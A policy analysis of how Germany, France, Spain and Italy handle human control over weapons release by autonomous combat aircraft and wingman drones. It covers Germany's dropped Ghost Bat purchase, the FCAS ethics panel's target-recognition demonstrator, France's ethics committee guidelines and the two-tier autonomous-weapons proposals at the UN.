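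In August, Boeing and Rheinmetall promised that German firms could add their own sensors, weapons and mission software, and that the intellectual property would stay in Germany. Boeing said its flight tests showed that the aircraft could meet German needs against air and ground targets (Australian Defence Magazine, *Boeing and Rheinmetall pitch Ghost Bat to Germany*, 2026). The claim about ground targets was optimistic, since Newdick and Rogoway reported the Ghost Bat's first bomb drop only in December.

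Airbus and the American company Kratos are offering the U740 Valkyrie. According to Großwald's *Airbus and Kratos Fly the U740 Valkyrie in Europe* (2026), it made its first European flight in October, with a rocket-assisted take-off and a top speed of Mach 0.8, and accepted new tasks in the air. A pilot who can change a wingman's orders in flight could also withdraw an approval to attack, as long as the link works.

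The ntv article *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026) reports that Helsing's entry, the CA-1 Europa, is due to make its first test flight in 2027 and that the company's AI, Centaur, beat human pilots several times in simulated air combat. An AI that flies better than a pilot does not need authority to fire, and flying and firing are easy to separate in software. But results like these will strengthen the argument that requiring a person to approve every shot only slows the aircraft down.

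InternetUA's *Німеччина відмовилася від прямої закупівлі MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (2026) adds General Atomics and its Gambit family to the possible competitors.

### Why Germany dropped the quick purchase

In mid-October 2026 Boeing confirmed that Germany's Defence Ministry had decided against buying the Ghost Bat directly. Conroy confirmed an open competition on 19 October, and Boeing plans to enter it with Rheinmetall, according to Militarnyi's *Germany Abandoned Plans to Directly Purchase MQ-28 Ghost Bat Uncrewed Fighter Jets* (2026). Tests could start in 2027. Newdick (2026), in *Germany Drops Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat Rapid Procurement Plan*, expects the competition to run into the next decade.

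The ministry gave no reasons in public, citing procurement rules and the need for parliament to consider such matters first. The known reasons come from internal German documents that Politico obtained, which the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) summarizes in detail in *轉向歐洲自主！德國改「競爭優先」路線 要MQ-28幽靈蝙蝠「入列排隊」*. Officials had considered buying about 12 Ghost Bats as a stopgap while a competition went ahead, at an initial cost of more than €800 million. They concluded that the aircraft would need extensive changes before it could attack ground targets as Germany wanted, and that these would not be finished by 2029. The German-led alternatives were not mature enough either. A competition would give German and European companies more time, and Berlin wanted firmer control over sensitive mission software.

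Nobody involved has publicly named human control over weapons release as a reason for the decision, though the internal papers may discuss it. Boeing had good reason to answer such an objection, but its August offer focused on speed, German industry and ground attack. Parliament had blocked the Heron TP on ethical grounds, but it did not block this purchase. The ministry gave up the plan before the budget committee had a contract to vote on.

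The demand for control over software bears indirectly on human control over weapons release, because whoever can change the mission software can change the limits on release that engineers have built into it. If only Boeing could change it, Germany would depend on the company to put a German rule into the aircraft. With its own access, Germany could enforce such a rule itself, but it would not be obliged to have one, and a later government could remove the rule without asking anyone abroad.

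### Whether the opposition still binds

The decisions of 2026 suggest that German opposition to autonomous killing has lost much of its power to stop a purchase. In 2020 the SPD delayed the purchase of missiles that a human crew would fire. The same party was in government in 2026 when parliament bought munitions designed to keep working without a data link and funded the development of a combat system whose components were not publicly known.

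German opposition to autonomous killing may still limit what the government buys. Parliament can attach conditions to the eventual contract for a wingman, which will be worth far more than €25 million. Ministers still promise that people will decide on lethal force, and a government that openly bought an aircraft to find and attack targets by itself would have to explain the change to the SPD and the Greens. This opposition probably still rules out a wingman that a minister would have to describe as fully autonomous, but it has much less influence over one that keeps a person somewhere in the process, as every serious design does.

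### The five questions

1. **Who must judge?** A person, according to repeated political promises. For the Heron TP it is the crew. No published rule names a pilot, battle manager or commander for wingmen.
2. **At what moment?** The Heron TP's crew decides at the time of firing. For wingmen, nothing public fixes the moment.
3. **Does each attack need its own approval?** The speeches suggest so, but no published rule requires it, and the 2021 coalition agreement condemned only weapons completely removed from human control.
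4. **Who reviews the weapon?** The Defence Ministry carries out the Article 36 review. The budget committee must also approve the contract. This gives elected politicians a veto before purchase, but they have no routine vote on later software updates.
5. **Is the rule law, or can someone waive it?** The Basic Law and humanitarian law bind the armed forces. The promise to reject autonomous weapons was political, and the 2025 coalition did not renew it. If the budget committee attached a condition on weapons release to a contract, a later committee could lift it.

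### Cases A and B under the German position

In Case A, a person approves one identified aircraft as a target and the wingman picks the moment of launch. This fits every version of the German promise because a person has decided on that particular attack. Members of parliament who took the promise seriously would still want to know how long the approval lasts.

Case B, the authorization to attack any hostile aircraft in an area for ten minutes, is legally unsettled and politically risky. It looks unacceptable under the 2013 wording, since the software decides to fire on each aircraft, but could be acceptable under the 2021 wording, because a commander chose the area and the time. Neither text is in force today. A defence minister could justify such an authorization over the Baltic in a war with Russia, but would find it very hard to reconcile with the assurance that a human always decides.

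Germany's interest in ground attack makes the choice between separate and advance approval harder than either case suggests. Suppose a commander authorizes a wingman to bomb any air-defence radar it finds in an area within ten minutes. Software can recognize a radar more easily than a hostile aircraft because the radar's transmissions reveal it. But the radar may stand beside a block of flats, and someone has to weigh the risk to the people inside against the value of destroying it. A pilot who approved each strike separately could look at the building first, while a commander who gave approval in advance would have to make that judgment before anyone knew where the radar was.

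## The German ethics panel for the Future Combat Air System

German ministers promised that people would control FCAS's weapons, but engineers need more precise instructions. In 2019 Airbus, which led the German side of the program, and the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up an expert panel to turn ethical and legal principles into design requirements. The panel's German name means roughly "working group on responsibility for technology", and it publishes in English as the FCAS Forum.

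The panel's main project was a simulator in which an operator looks for air-defence vehicles among ordinary trucks. Its minutes are an unusually open record of engineers, officers and researchers arguing about a weapon that had not been built, but they contain no rule on weapons release.

### Members and powers

According to a timeline in *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* (Koch and Grohs, 2023), FKIE proposed making ethics part of the engineering plan for FCAS in early 2019, and Airbus proposed a joint panel. The panel first met that September in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. Its two founders led the work: Wolfgang Koch, who is FKIE's chief scientist, and Florian Keisinger, who managed Airbus's campaign for FCAS.

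Both organizations had a stake in the program. Fraunhofer's president, Reimund Neugebauer, said in SLDinfo's *FCAS Expert Commission on the Responsible Use of Technologies* (2020) that its defence institutes had joined the FCAS industrial consortium in 2019.

The panel's home page, FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, lists 16 experts. Three work for Airbus, one is Koch and one is a Foreign Office official. The other 11 are mostly from think tanks, universities and research bodies, and include two theologians and a novelist, Nora Bossong. The meeting attendance lists in FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* also include the Defence Ministry's heads of FCAS, the deputy chief of the air force and the president of the foreign intelligence service. Arms control researchers attended too, but no group that campaigns against autonomous weapons did.

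The panel can only advise. Fraunhofer FKIE announced that the panel would "define and propose" ethical and legal guard rails, but the ministry can ignore them when it writes requirements, and so can Airbus when it designs the system. Members are unpaid and answer only to their own consciences, not to their employers. The founders planned two meetings a year and promised to publish the results. They published agendas, slides and minutes, but the minutes seldom name the speaker, so readers often cannot tell whether an objection came from a general or a theologian.

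### What the founders meant by full control

Keisinger and Koch, the panel's founders, stated the aim as a system under the full control of a responsible human operator at all times and in all circumstances. They meant something looser than requiring a person to approve every shot. In their April 2020 article, *Defence and responsibility*, they ranked responsibility above being in or on the loop. They thought automated decisions could be justified where people react too slowly or face too much data, as long as people had written the rules and could judge whether those rules suited the mission.

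Koch (2022) was more explicit in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*. He wrote that fully automated weapons on uncrewed aircraft may be justifiable, and sometimes necessary, if the design guarantees that an identifiable person is always responsible.

This is close to the British position, in which a commander can exercise control by setting limits beforehand. Case A, in which a person approves the target, fits easily. Case B, the ten-minute authorization, could also fit, because an identifiable commander chooses the rules and gives the authorization. But Case B would be hard to justify in crowded airspace, because the founders also require that people be able to judge whether the rules suit the mission.

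Azzano, Boria and colleagues at Airbus took a more cautious line in a white paper for the panel, *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*. They considered a conservative attitude to autonomy in weapons mandatory, since binding international rules might be more than a decade away. They also listed weapons release and the loss of a data link, the two situations that matter most for a wingman, among those that still needed a definition of meaningful human control.

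### From principles to requirements

The panel wanted to give engineers ethical requirements precise enough to build and test, like those they normally receive for range, weight and radar performance. It calls this method "ethics by design". For example, a requirement could be that the operator can see which sensor led the software to label an object hostile, and Koch planned a function of that kind.

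The Airbus engineers began with a civilian checklist of 131 questions that experts had written for the European Commission to assess whether AI is trustworthy. They identified eight uses of AI in FCAS, ranging from maintenance to weapon aiming. They tested the transparency and accountability questions on one of these uses, target identification, and found that about 90 percent applied. They left the questions on human oversight, which bear most directly on weapons release, for later work.

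FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021) records that one participant at the April 2021 meeting was not convinced by the high score, objecting that the checklist applied just as well to Facebook and that no design could follow from it. The objection is fair, since a question that fits almost any software gives an engineer little guidance about a particular aircraft. The participant wanted pilots and other stakeholders to examine each use closely and engineers to receive the results as standards.

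Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna, had offered a more systematic method in October 2020. A team first works out whom the system will affect, directly or indirectly. It then lists the values at stake for those people, sometimes as many as 200 values, and managers rank the list. Engineers turn the highest-ranked values into technical requirements. Spiekermann complained that companies were adopting lists of principles mainly to show the press. The FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020) records a critic's reply that her method would also end in an "industry list". Koch later promoted a related engineering standard, IEEE 7000. By March 2023 the panel was discussing why that standard, written for civilian products, might not fully suit FCAS.

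Koch's own paper concentrates on rules of engagement, because they are already written down and bind the people who use the weapon. Programmers can encode some of them directly, for example by blocking attacks inside a forbidden zone or preventing automatic attacks when the system's confidence in a target falls below a set level. Koch concedes that they cannot encode the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. Even choosing a confidence level is a problem, since it might mean accepting attacks on two civilians in every hundred.

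Koch therefore proposes a software assistant that checks the simple rules and leaves the complex ones to a person. The software could take over more of the rules as operators learn to trust it. He expects people to keep making the value judgments because no technical solution is in sight. If that is the reason, better software could reduce the human share of the decision without anyone deciding on principle how small it may become.

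### The demonstrator

In August 2021 Airbus hired FKIE and the Munich company Data Machine Intelligence Solutions to build a demonstrator of explainable AI, according to the science news service idw. Explainable AI methods show people what led software to a result. The partners hoped to lay the foundations for certifying FCAS and approving it on ethical grounds (Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*).

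In a fictional war, an uncrewed aircraft flies ahead of the main force sent to destroy a power relay station near the Swiss town of Affoltern am Albis. The enemy guards the station with SA-22s, Russian air-defence vehicles that carry 12 missiles, cannon and radar on a heavy truck. An SA-22 can launch a missile just four to six seconds after acquiring a target. The operator must check as many suspected vehicles as possible before the enemy notices the aircraft and shoots it down.

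*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator*, a set of FCAS Forum slides from October 2021, describes a deliberately difficult scenario. Two SA-22 batteries stand near the station at the start and two more drive in, while military convoys pass through the area as distractions. Civilian trucks and trucks from the operator's own army look similar to the SA-22. Crews can hide the missiles under a tarpaulin, and the United Arab Emirates mounts the SA-22 on German trucks.

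Airbus's recognition software marked objects in the video shown to the operator and gave each a score. Four suspected vehicles in the October slides scored between 62 and 83 percent. The operator could open one of them to see the features the software had picked out, such as a radar or a cannon, along with fields for intercepted signals and the rules of engagement.

*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that adds a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that mattered most to the software's answer. The heatmap is produced with LIME, a method that feeds the software many altered copies of the picture and records how the answer changes. Airbus supplied its recognition software as a black box, so the team needed a method that didn't require access to its inner workings. The heatmap is therefore an estimate of what influenced the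 software, and it can be wrong.

The operator in the demonstrator could confirm a detection, reject it or mark it for further investigation. The first sketch, from April 2021, had buttons labeled "Engage" and "Ignore" (FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021)). A participant suggested three gradations that month, which may have led to the change. The demonstrator now covers only the identification of an object, whereas pressing "Engage" would have authorized an attack on it.

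The best evidence of what the panel learned is the October 2021 discussion recorded in the FCAS Forum's minutes (2021). The German Air Force had said that finding the vehicles in this scenario would be hopeless without AI. The percentages caused the most trouble, since some people consider 80 percent high and others low. One participant pointed out that rules of engagement never give a figure at which a target counts as confirmed, so the person who acts has to be sure and is legally responsible. Another replied that operators always act on probabilities, for example in fog or under stress.

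Members also distinguished recognizing a vehicle from deciding whether it is a lawful target, a harder task that the software did not attempt. Some asked what the scenario's ethical problem was supposed to be. These are useful criticisms of a prototype, but they came from a discussion held before anyone had measured how operators performed.

Koch planned to have people search for vehicles, both with and without AI assistance, under stress as realistic as possible, and compare the results. Osswald and colleagues describe an interface that records users' reactions but report no findings from users. They used synthetic video from an Airbus pilot-training system instead of film from a real aircraft.

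It therefore remains unknown whether the heatmap helps operators catch mistakes. It could show that the software had mistaken the crane on a construction truck for a missile launcher. But on a well-made decoy, it would highlight the fake radar and make the wrong label look more convincing. The operator also depends on the software to detect vehicles. Koch acknowledged that AI alone was designating the targets for review and that this could be seen as unethical.

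It is also unclear whether pilots would have enough time to decide. At the April 2021 meeting, a participant said that 30 seconds for a decision was very unrealistic in an aircraft, where three to five seconds is usual. Others replied that satellites and other sensors could supply information earlier, and that pilots who no longer had to do much flying would have more attention to spare. Both would help, but without tests under time pressure it is hard to know whether anyone could read a heatmap in five seconds. The published scenario also contains no enemy aircraft, jammed link or approval that expires, so it provides no evidence on either case A or case B.

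### How much autonomy the members would accept

The sharpest recorded disagreement came in October 2020, when Thomas Grohs, Airbus's chief engineer for FCAS, said that the human operator had ultimate control and that the system should decide only at the lowest possible level. He suggested building in deliberate pauses where people would have to question a decision. Koch replied in effect that the enemy might not allow time for this. He said that people often cannot react manually to very agile threats such as autonomous weapons, so it would be necessary to justify a high degree of automation and decide which tasks a machine may take over. He also distinguished between autonomous weapons that attack machines and those that attack people.

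One participant asked whether FCAS should include lethal autonomous weapons, given that nobody could stop the arms race. A speaker who wanted to keep German airspace safe from drones argued that only shooting them down would ultimately help, and that blanket bans would make the threat harder to understand.

Franz-Josef Overbeck, the Catholic bishop for the German armed forces, argued against fully autonomous weapons. He said that nobody would feel responsible for what such a weapon did, and that killing is never legitimate, least of all when nobody can take responsibility for it. He also warned that the human decision-maker could disappear behind the system.

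The founders' approach answers the first part of this, because it always names a responsible person, but it answers the warning less well. A commander can be formally responsible for an aircraft that chose its target five minutes later, on evidence the commander never saw, and the bishop was concerned with whether anyone had faced the decision to kill. Koch's distinction between machines and people offers some common ground, since both sides could accept automatic fire at an incoming missile, but it doesn't settle whether automatic fire at a piloted fighter is acceptable.

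Two years later, participants cited the Patriot air-defence system as reassurance. According to FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022), the system had worked with automation for 30 years without raising significant issues, and people performed its critical functions. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In the British case, the system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the crew relied on that classification and fired.

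The panel never agreed on a limit. In March 2023 its members were still asking what people should do in FCAS and where the system needed human control, according to FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023). They agreed that the answer depends heavily on the operation and that someone must define guard rails for the machine.

### Whether the panel changed anything

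No publicly known requirement, contract clause or aircraft design change for FCAS comes from the panel. The demonstrator contract is the clearest result of its work. The new buttons are the clearest sign that a discussion may have changed a design, though only a simulator's. Koch and Grohs were unsure of the panel's effect. They end their timeline with a new technology roadmap due in July 2023 and ask whether it would put the panel's insights into practice.

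The panel did reach other specialists. Koch and Keisinger presented its work at an international summit on military AI in The Hague in 2023, and a white paper by the European Defence Agency (2025) has a section on the Airbus engineers' paper. The panel may also have had influence that outsiders cannot see, because the officers in charge of FCAS attended its meetings and could have taken ideas back to their offices.

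Critics can object that Airbus, a manufacturer, helped to start the panel. Fraunhofer FKIE called it independent, but FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), a set of Airbus slides, describes a forum "driven by Airbus and Fraunhofer". Airbus also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Dirk Hoke, then head of its defence business, told SLDinfo that the system had to be exportable, and a speaker at the 2020 meeting suggested that building in legal compliance could improve export prospects.

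The founders reply that members follow their own consciences and that the format depends on criticism. The minutes partly support this, because the panel published doubts about its founders' methods and the simulator. Azzano and colleagues add that Airbus controls the system's technical details, so a panel without the company would have struggled to influence them. But the founders also invited the members and built the simulator under discussion. Members' freedom to criticize at meetings is a weaker safeguard than an outside body that can test the product.

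A second weakness was that the panel stayed almost entirely German while writing principles for an aircraft that Germany could not design alone. The founders had promised to widen it, and a Spanish colonel, Luis Villar, attended in October 2021, but the attendance lists for 2022 and 2023 name no French or Spanish official. Speakers in 2020 expected France, which had its own defence ethics committee, to accept guidelines more readily than binding rules. They also advised against pressing Germany's domestic debate on its partners.

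The panel's lack of formal power may have mattered most. Its members argued in the FCAS Forum's *Ethics of defence* that the early phase of development was the right time for the debate, and early advice is easier to follow. But no published rule required the ministry or Airbus even to explain why they had rejected a proposal. John Reyels, a Foreign Office official on the panel, warned in 2020 that it would be a disaster if nobody implemented what the group had discussed.

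### After the joint fighter

The last meeting listed on the panel's website was on 31 March 2023. Members may have met since without publishing anything, but the founders had promised two meetings a year and public minutes, so the panel has at least stopped working as they announced. There is no public sign that it has met since France and Germany gave up the joint fighter in June 2026.

The panel's work could have carried over to the combat cloud, the part of FCAS that the governments want to keep. In 2023, Koch and Grohs presented a proposal to extend the demonstrator to cover how people would use the cloud, with feedback from the German Air Force. This would have been a sensible next step, because a pilot would receive target labels from many aircraft through the network and would need to know where each label came from. It is not publicly known whether anyone funded the extension.

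The other possible successors are German aircraft. Two days after the joint fighter project collapsed, Euronews' *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026) reported on a German-backed, Airbus-led project for a new fighter. Airbus is also competing to supply Germany's wingmen. The company owns the demonstrator's recognition software and can reuse it without consulting the panel. No public document requires either aircraft to include the heatmap or any other explanation of a target label. The Defence Ministry could still add such a requirement to the wingman competition and have pilots test the explanations with five seconds to decide.

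## France's limit on full autonomy and the two-tier proposal

The German ethics panel never agreed on how much a machine may decide, but France settled its position in 2021. It renounces fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defines these narrowly as weapons that can change their own orders. A wingman that picks its targets within limits set by a commander is only "partially autonomous", and France accepts it under human command. France and Germany included this distinction in a proposal at the UN talks in Geneva, and Spain and Italy later joined the proposal.

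### Where France draws the line

France renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons before it defined them. In a speech at Saclay, near Paris, in April 2019, the armed forces minister promised that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day". In January 2020 the minister asked the Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body, for its view of autonomous lethal weapons, and the committee responded with its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021). The committee reports directly to the minister, according to one of its members writing in War on the Rocks.

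The committee sorted weapons by what their software may decide:

- **Automated weapons** react to something simple. A naval mine that detects a warship is one, and so is the fuze that detonates an air-to-air missile near its target. Software that holds an aircraft's altitude also counts as mere automation.
- **Partially autonomous lethal weapons** can identify, classify, intercept and engage targets. Commanders assign them these tasks after assessing the situation, under their own responsibility and within limits of time and space.
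- **Fully autonomous lethal weapons** can change their own rules of operation, particularly on which targets to engage, and go beyond the framework that people set for them. They can act without any human commander having assessed the situation.

France's limit depends on who sets the terms of the mission, not who picks the target, because a partially autonomous weapon may engage targets. Suppose a commander orders a wingman to attack hostile aircraft inside a square of sea for ten minutes. If the wingman selects two aircraft there and shoots them down, it is partially autonomous. If it has been built to be able to decide to chase a third aircraft outside the square, it is fully autonomous, and the committee would have France refuse to use, build or export it.

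The committee's reasons help to explain this choice. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would break the chain of command and conflict with the constitutional principle that the country's leaders must be free to direct its armed forces. It also said that nobody could be sure such a weapon would comply with humanitarian law, and that using one would offend military ethics and the dignity of French soldiers. The committee was concerned mostly with the authority of the people who give the orders, whereas German opponents of autonomous killing start from the person who is killed. A wingman that stays within its orders does not threaten that authority, however many targets it selects.

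The committee worried about giving a machine the task of opening fire, which it thought could cause an identity crisis in the forces. It wanted people to assess, at every stage from research to use, whether this was acceptable for partially autonomous weapons, but it did not treat the issue as a reason to refuse these weapons.

In July 2020 two French members of parliament, Gouttefarde and Ganay, described lethal autonomous weapons as those that choose and engage a target, without human intervention, in a changing environment. That definition would cover case B, the ten-minute authorization. The committee quoted it but adopted a narrower one of its own, which is close to the one French diplomats were already using in Geneva.

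The committee insisted that the difference between full and partial autonomy could not rest only on people using a weapon properly. Technical safeguards, certification or the design itself also had to prevent misuse, so something in the aircraft or the organization around it would at least have to back up orders on how to use it. This is stricter than the position of Britain and the United States, which are readier to rely on policy alone. The committee also conceded that the distinction is not always clear, because in exceptional cases commanders might find it acceptable, and useful, for a weapon to override its specifications.

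### The conditions for partial autonomy

The committee listed five guarantees that France should have before it designs or uses a partially autonomous weapon, and called them the "5 Cs": command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence. It spelled them out in 25 guidelines, several of which would directly affect a wingman.

The guidelines on command require every mission to have a defined framework that sets the target, the limits of area and time, other constraints and the rules of engagement. The aircraft must never be able to leave this framework unless the chain of command intervenes. Only the chain of command may cancel a mission in progress or change its targets. Even in urgent cases, the system must alert commanders, who must explicitly validate any new framework. Commanders must evaluate the consequences of every lethal action.

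One wingman may not assign another a task outside the original framework without the same validation. This guideline would matter a great deal in a combat cloud, where software could pass targets between aircraft faster than a pilot could follow.

The guidelines on risk control and compliance call for legal checks throughout a weapon's life and a formal process for qualifying the functions in which software makes decisions. A commander may change a mission, but widening the conditions in which the aircraft operates requires a regulated technical and operational process. This resembles the American rule under which a substantially changed weapon goes back to senior officials, though the committee did not specify which officials would be involved. The committee also wanted lawyers and engineers, as well as units, to receive reports on how the weapon performed in use.

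Training should cover the system's limits and include everyone from strategic leaders to operators. Under the guidelines on confidence, France should also keep national control over the technology and software behind a weapon's critical functions, including their production and maintenance. Germany wanted similar control when it dropped its quick purchase of the Ghost Bat. The two governments will find it hard to share a wingman if each insists on controlling the software.

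The guidelines leave some gaps that matter for aircraft. They call for emergency deactivation systems only "if necessary", and they don't cover what an aircraft should do when it loses its link. They refer throughout to "the command" without specifying whether that includes a pilot in the formation or only someone more senior. Software that keeps learning during a mission is the most plausible way for a weapon to change its own rules, yet the committee asked only for clearly specified conditions for such learning.

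The opinion is advisory, but the government adopted its central distinction, and French diplomats in Geneva presented national policies based on the committee's recommendations. In January 2025 the committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense) published a broader opinion on the armed forces' use of AI, with nine principles and 12 recommendations.

### Spain's own statements

Spain, the third partner in FCAS, has published much less. In a 2025 submission to the UN, it said it expected military AI to make decisions faster and more precise, and that it always keeps human control in view and does not delegate responsibility to machines. At an international summit on responsible military AI that it hosted in A Coruña in 2026, Spain argued that people must always remain responsible for military AI and in control of it, above all when making "critical decisions" about using force, according to its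 Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The chief of the defence staff, Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, told the summit that the armed forces wanted AI only within a strict legal and ethical control framework, the defence ministry's magazine Revista Española de Defensa (2026) reported.

In these statements, Spain supports human control but does not define a critical decision. Spain is stricter than France if the term means the choice of each target, but the two agree if it means the order that starts the mission. The joint UN papers Spain has signed are better evidence because they go into detail, and they suggest that Spain leans towards the French view.

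The five questions therefore have fuller answers for France than for Spain.

| Question | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must judge?** | The chain of command; the ethics committee's guidelines do not choose between pilot, battle manager and senior commander | A person, according to official statements |
| **At what moment?** | When commanders set the mission's framework, and again if it has to change | Not stated nationally |
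| **Does each attack need its own approval?** | No, if it falls within the framework | Not stated nationally; the joint papers do not clearly require it |
| **Who reviews the weapon?** | The state, under Article 36; the committee also wants formal qualification of critical functions | The state, under Article 36 |
| **Is the rule law, or can someone waive it?** | The renunciation is government policy and the guidelines are advice, though the committee thinks the constitution already rules out full autonomy; humanitarian law binds | Political statements; humanitarian law binds |

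### From a declaration to elements of a treaty

France and Germany first proposed a legally non-binding political declaration in November 2017. They also wanted a committee of technical experts to follow developments in the field. Völkerrechtsblog's *Seeking the Holy Grail* discusses the idea as part of an argument for soft law, meaning commitments without legal force that can prepare the way for binding rules.

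Two papers dated 27 September 2021 set out a structure for such rules. France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) adopted the ethics committee's distinction between full and partial autonomy and argued that the two need different measures. France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) contains the same idea but does not use the word "partially". Under the outline, states would commit not to develop or use fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human chain of command and control", and would regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. The German coalition agreement of that year rejected weapons completely removed from human control, in nearly the same terms.

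Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) urged the Group of Governmental Experts to seek consensus on what they now called a two-tier approach. Spain joined that year, and Italy did not take part.

The French and German group produced no successor to its proposal in 2023. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists six working papers for that year's talks, none of them from the group. In March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also noted that there was no revised proposal, although it found most European states open to progress.

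Italy joined in March 2024, when the next paper appeared. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, lists the paper's sponsors in *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* as Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway. Spain did not sponsor it, and neither did Finland, the Netherlands or Sweden. Spain's absence probably doesn't signal a change of policy, because all four returned as sponsors of a 2025 paper on the "human element", listed in the group's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. That paper's 11 sponsors are exactly the states that had signed in 2022 or 2024.

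| Date | Proposal | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Political declaration and expert committee | France, Germany |
| September 2021 | Outline of a ban and regulations | France, Germany |
| July 2022 | Two-tier approach | Finland, France, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, **Spain**, Sweden |
| March 2024 | Elements of an instrument with two tiers | Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, **Italy**, Luxembourg, Norway |
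| 2025 | The "human element" | Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, **Italy**, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, **Spain**, Sweden |

The two-tier structure, at least, has spread well beyond Europe. In November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of 42 parties to the CCW, including all three FCAS partners and Italy. They considered the Group's two-tier draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Britain, Japan, Australia and the United States did not sign, and had been submitting their own drafts.

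### What the first tier prohibits

The fullest version of the proposal is the text, based on the March 2024 paper, that France (2024) attached to a submission to the UN Secretary-General. It covers weapons that, once activated, can identify, select, track and attack targets without further human intervention. The French ethics committee had used "lethal autonomous weapon systems" only for the weapons it rejected, but the 2024 sponsors used the term for both lawful and unlawful weapons. A French official can therefore renounce such weapons in the committee's sense while proposing rules for using them in the sponsors' sense.

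Four kinds would be illegal:

- weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot tell civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight from enemy combatants;
- weapons whose effects people cannot limit, anticipate and control, as the law requires in the circumstances of their use;
- weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command;
- weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

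France contributed the third item, which the sponsors define as weapons that can set their own objectives, or can modify their program or mission framework without any human validation. The other three items apply existing humanitarian law to autonomous weapons.

Case A is nowhere near this tier, because a person approved the one target and the wingman cannot replace it with another.

Case B also falls outside the ban on full autonomy, because the commander sets the area, the ten minutes and the type of target, and the wingman does not alter them. Whether the other prohibitions apply depends on the software. Suppose tests showed that the wingman often mistook airliners with failed transponders for bombers. Its owners might still be able to anticipate and limit the effects over a closed stretch of ocean, but they could not do so near an air route. The second prohibition would then apply to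 use near the route, even if the commander's order was clear.

Italy sponsored a text that would normally regulate case B rather than ban it, which also fills part of the gap in Italy's record. The text shows how Italian diplomats would classify such a weapon, but not what an Italian pilot's orders would allow.

### What the second tier requires

A weapon outside the first tier would still have to meet conditions throughout its life. Under the 2024 text, states should assess whether the weapon can comply with the law, given its tasks and intended targets. They should also test how reliable and predictable it is and how it is likely to perform in the expected conditions.

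States should also "control, limit or otherwise affect" the types of targets, and the duration, area and scale of operations. In case B, the targets are hostile aircraft, the duration is ten minutes and the area is the one on the commander's map. Scale could mean a maximum number of attacks. A single wingman with two missiles can make at most two attacks, but a commander with eight wingmen would need to set a maximum.

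People must define and validate the rules of engagement and a precise framework for each mission. During the mission they must be able to monitor the weapon and approve any substantial change to the framework. Operators and commanders need enough training to understand how the weapon works, predict what it will do and explain afterwards what it did. The sponsors also want safeguards against biased software, unintended attacks, loss of control and diversion to terrorists.

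On accountability, the 2024 sponsors restate that a state answers for what its forces do with these weapons and that nobody can transfer individual responsibility to a machine. They call for national laws that allow investigation of suspected war crimes. The 2022 text called for more concrete measures, including a post-attack review of what the weapon had done, procedures for reporting violations, and disciplinary measures or prosecution. For a wingman, the review would presumably require a record of why the software labelled a track as hostile, but the sponsors excused states from the review where it was not technically or operationally feasible.

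For case A, these rules partly settle whether an approval to attack expires and whether it can be withdrawn, which most of the national policies leave open. A mission framework limited in time implies that the approval expires, although the text gives no expiry time. It is less clear that the person could withdraw it earlier. In 2022 the sponsors listed communication links and an ability to deactivate the weapon, "unless technically not feasible", but the list of human controls in the 2024 text includes neither.

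Case B has to meet the same duties, and an air force with good testing could meet most of them over the ocean. It would be harder to meet the requirement that people be in a position to judge distinction, proportionality and precautions, and "thus take critical decisions over the use of force". A commander can make that judgment for the whole ten minutes when issuing the order. But in 2022 the sponsors listed this requirement under use, after separate duties for development and deployment, which suggests a judgment made closer to the attack. France also wants people to have sufficient information given what they know about the potential target, and in case B the commander knows only what kind of target to expect.

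If an enemy jams the link, nobody can approve a change to the mission. The most natural reading of the text allows the wingman to finish the ten minutes within its existing limits, because no change is needed. A stricter reading could require it to stop, because the text includes a duty to monitor the weapon during deployment. The sponsors did not choose between these readings, so France and Spain could both support the text while building opposite answers into their aircraft.

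### Whether the ban covers anything an army wants

Critics of the proposal think its main prohibition is empty. In *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere*, Moyes and Sohrabi (2023) recall that their campaign group, Article 36, criticized the ban in the 2022 paper as "fantastical". They also warn that wide support for a two-tier approach can hide major differences over what belongs in each tier.

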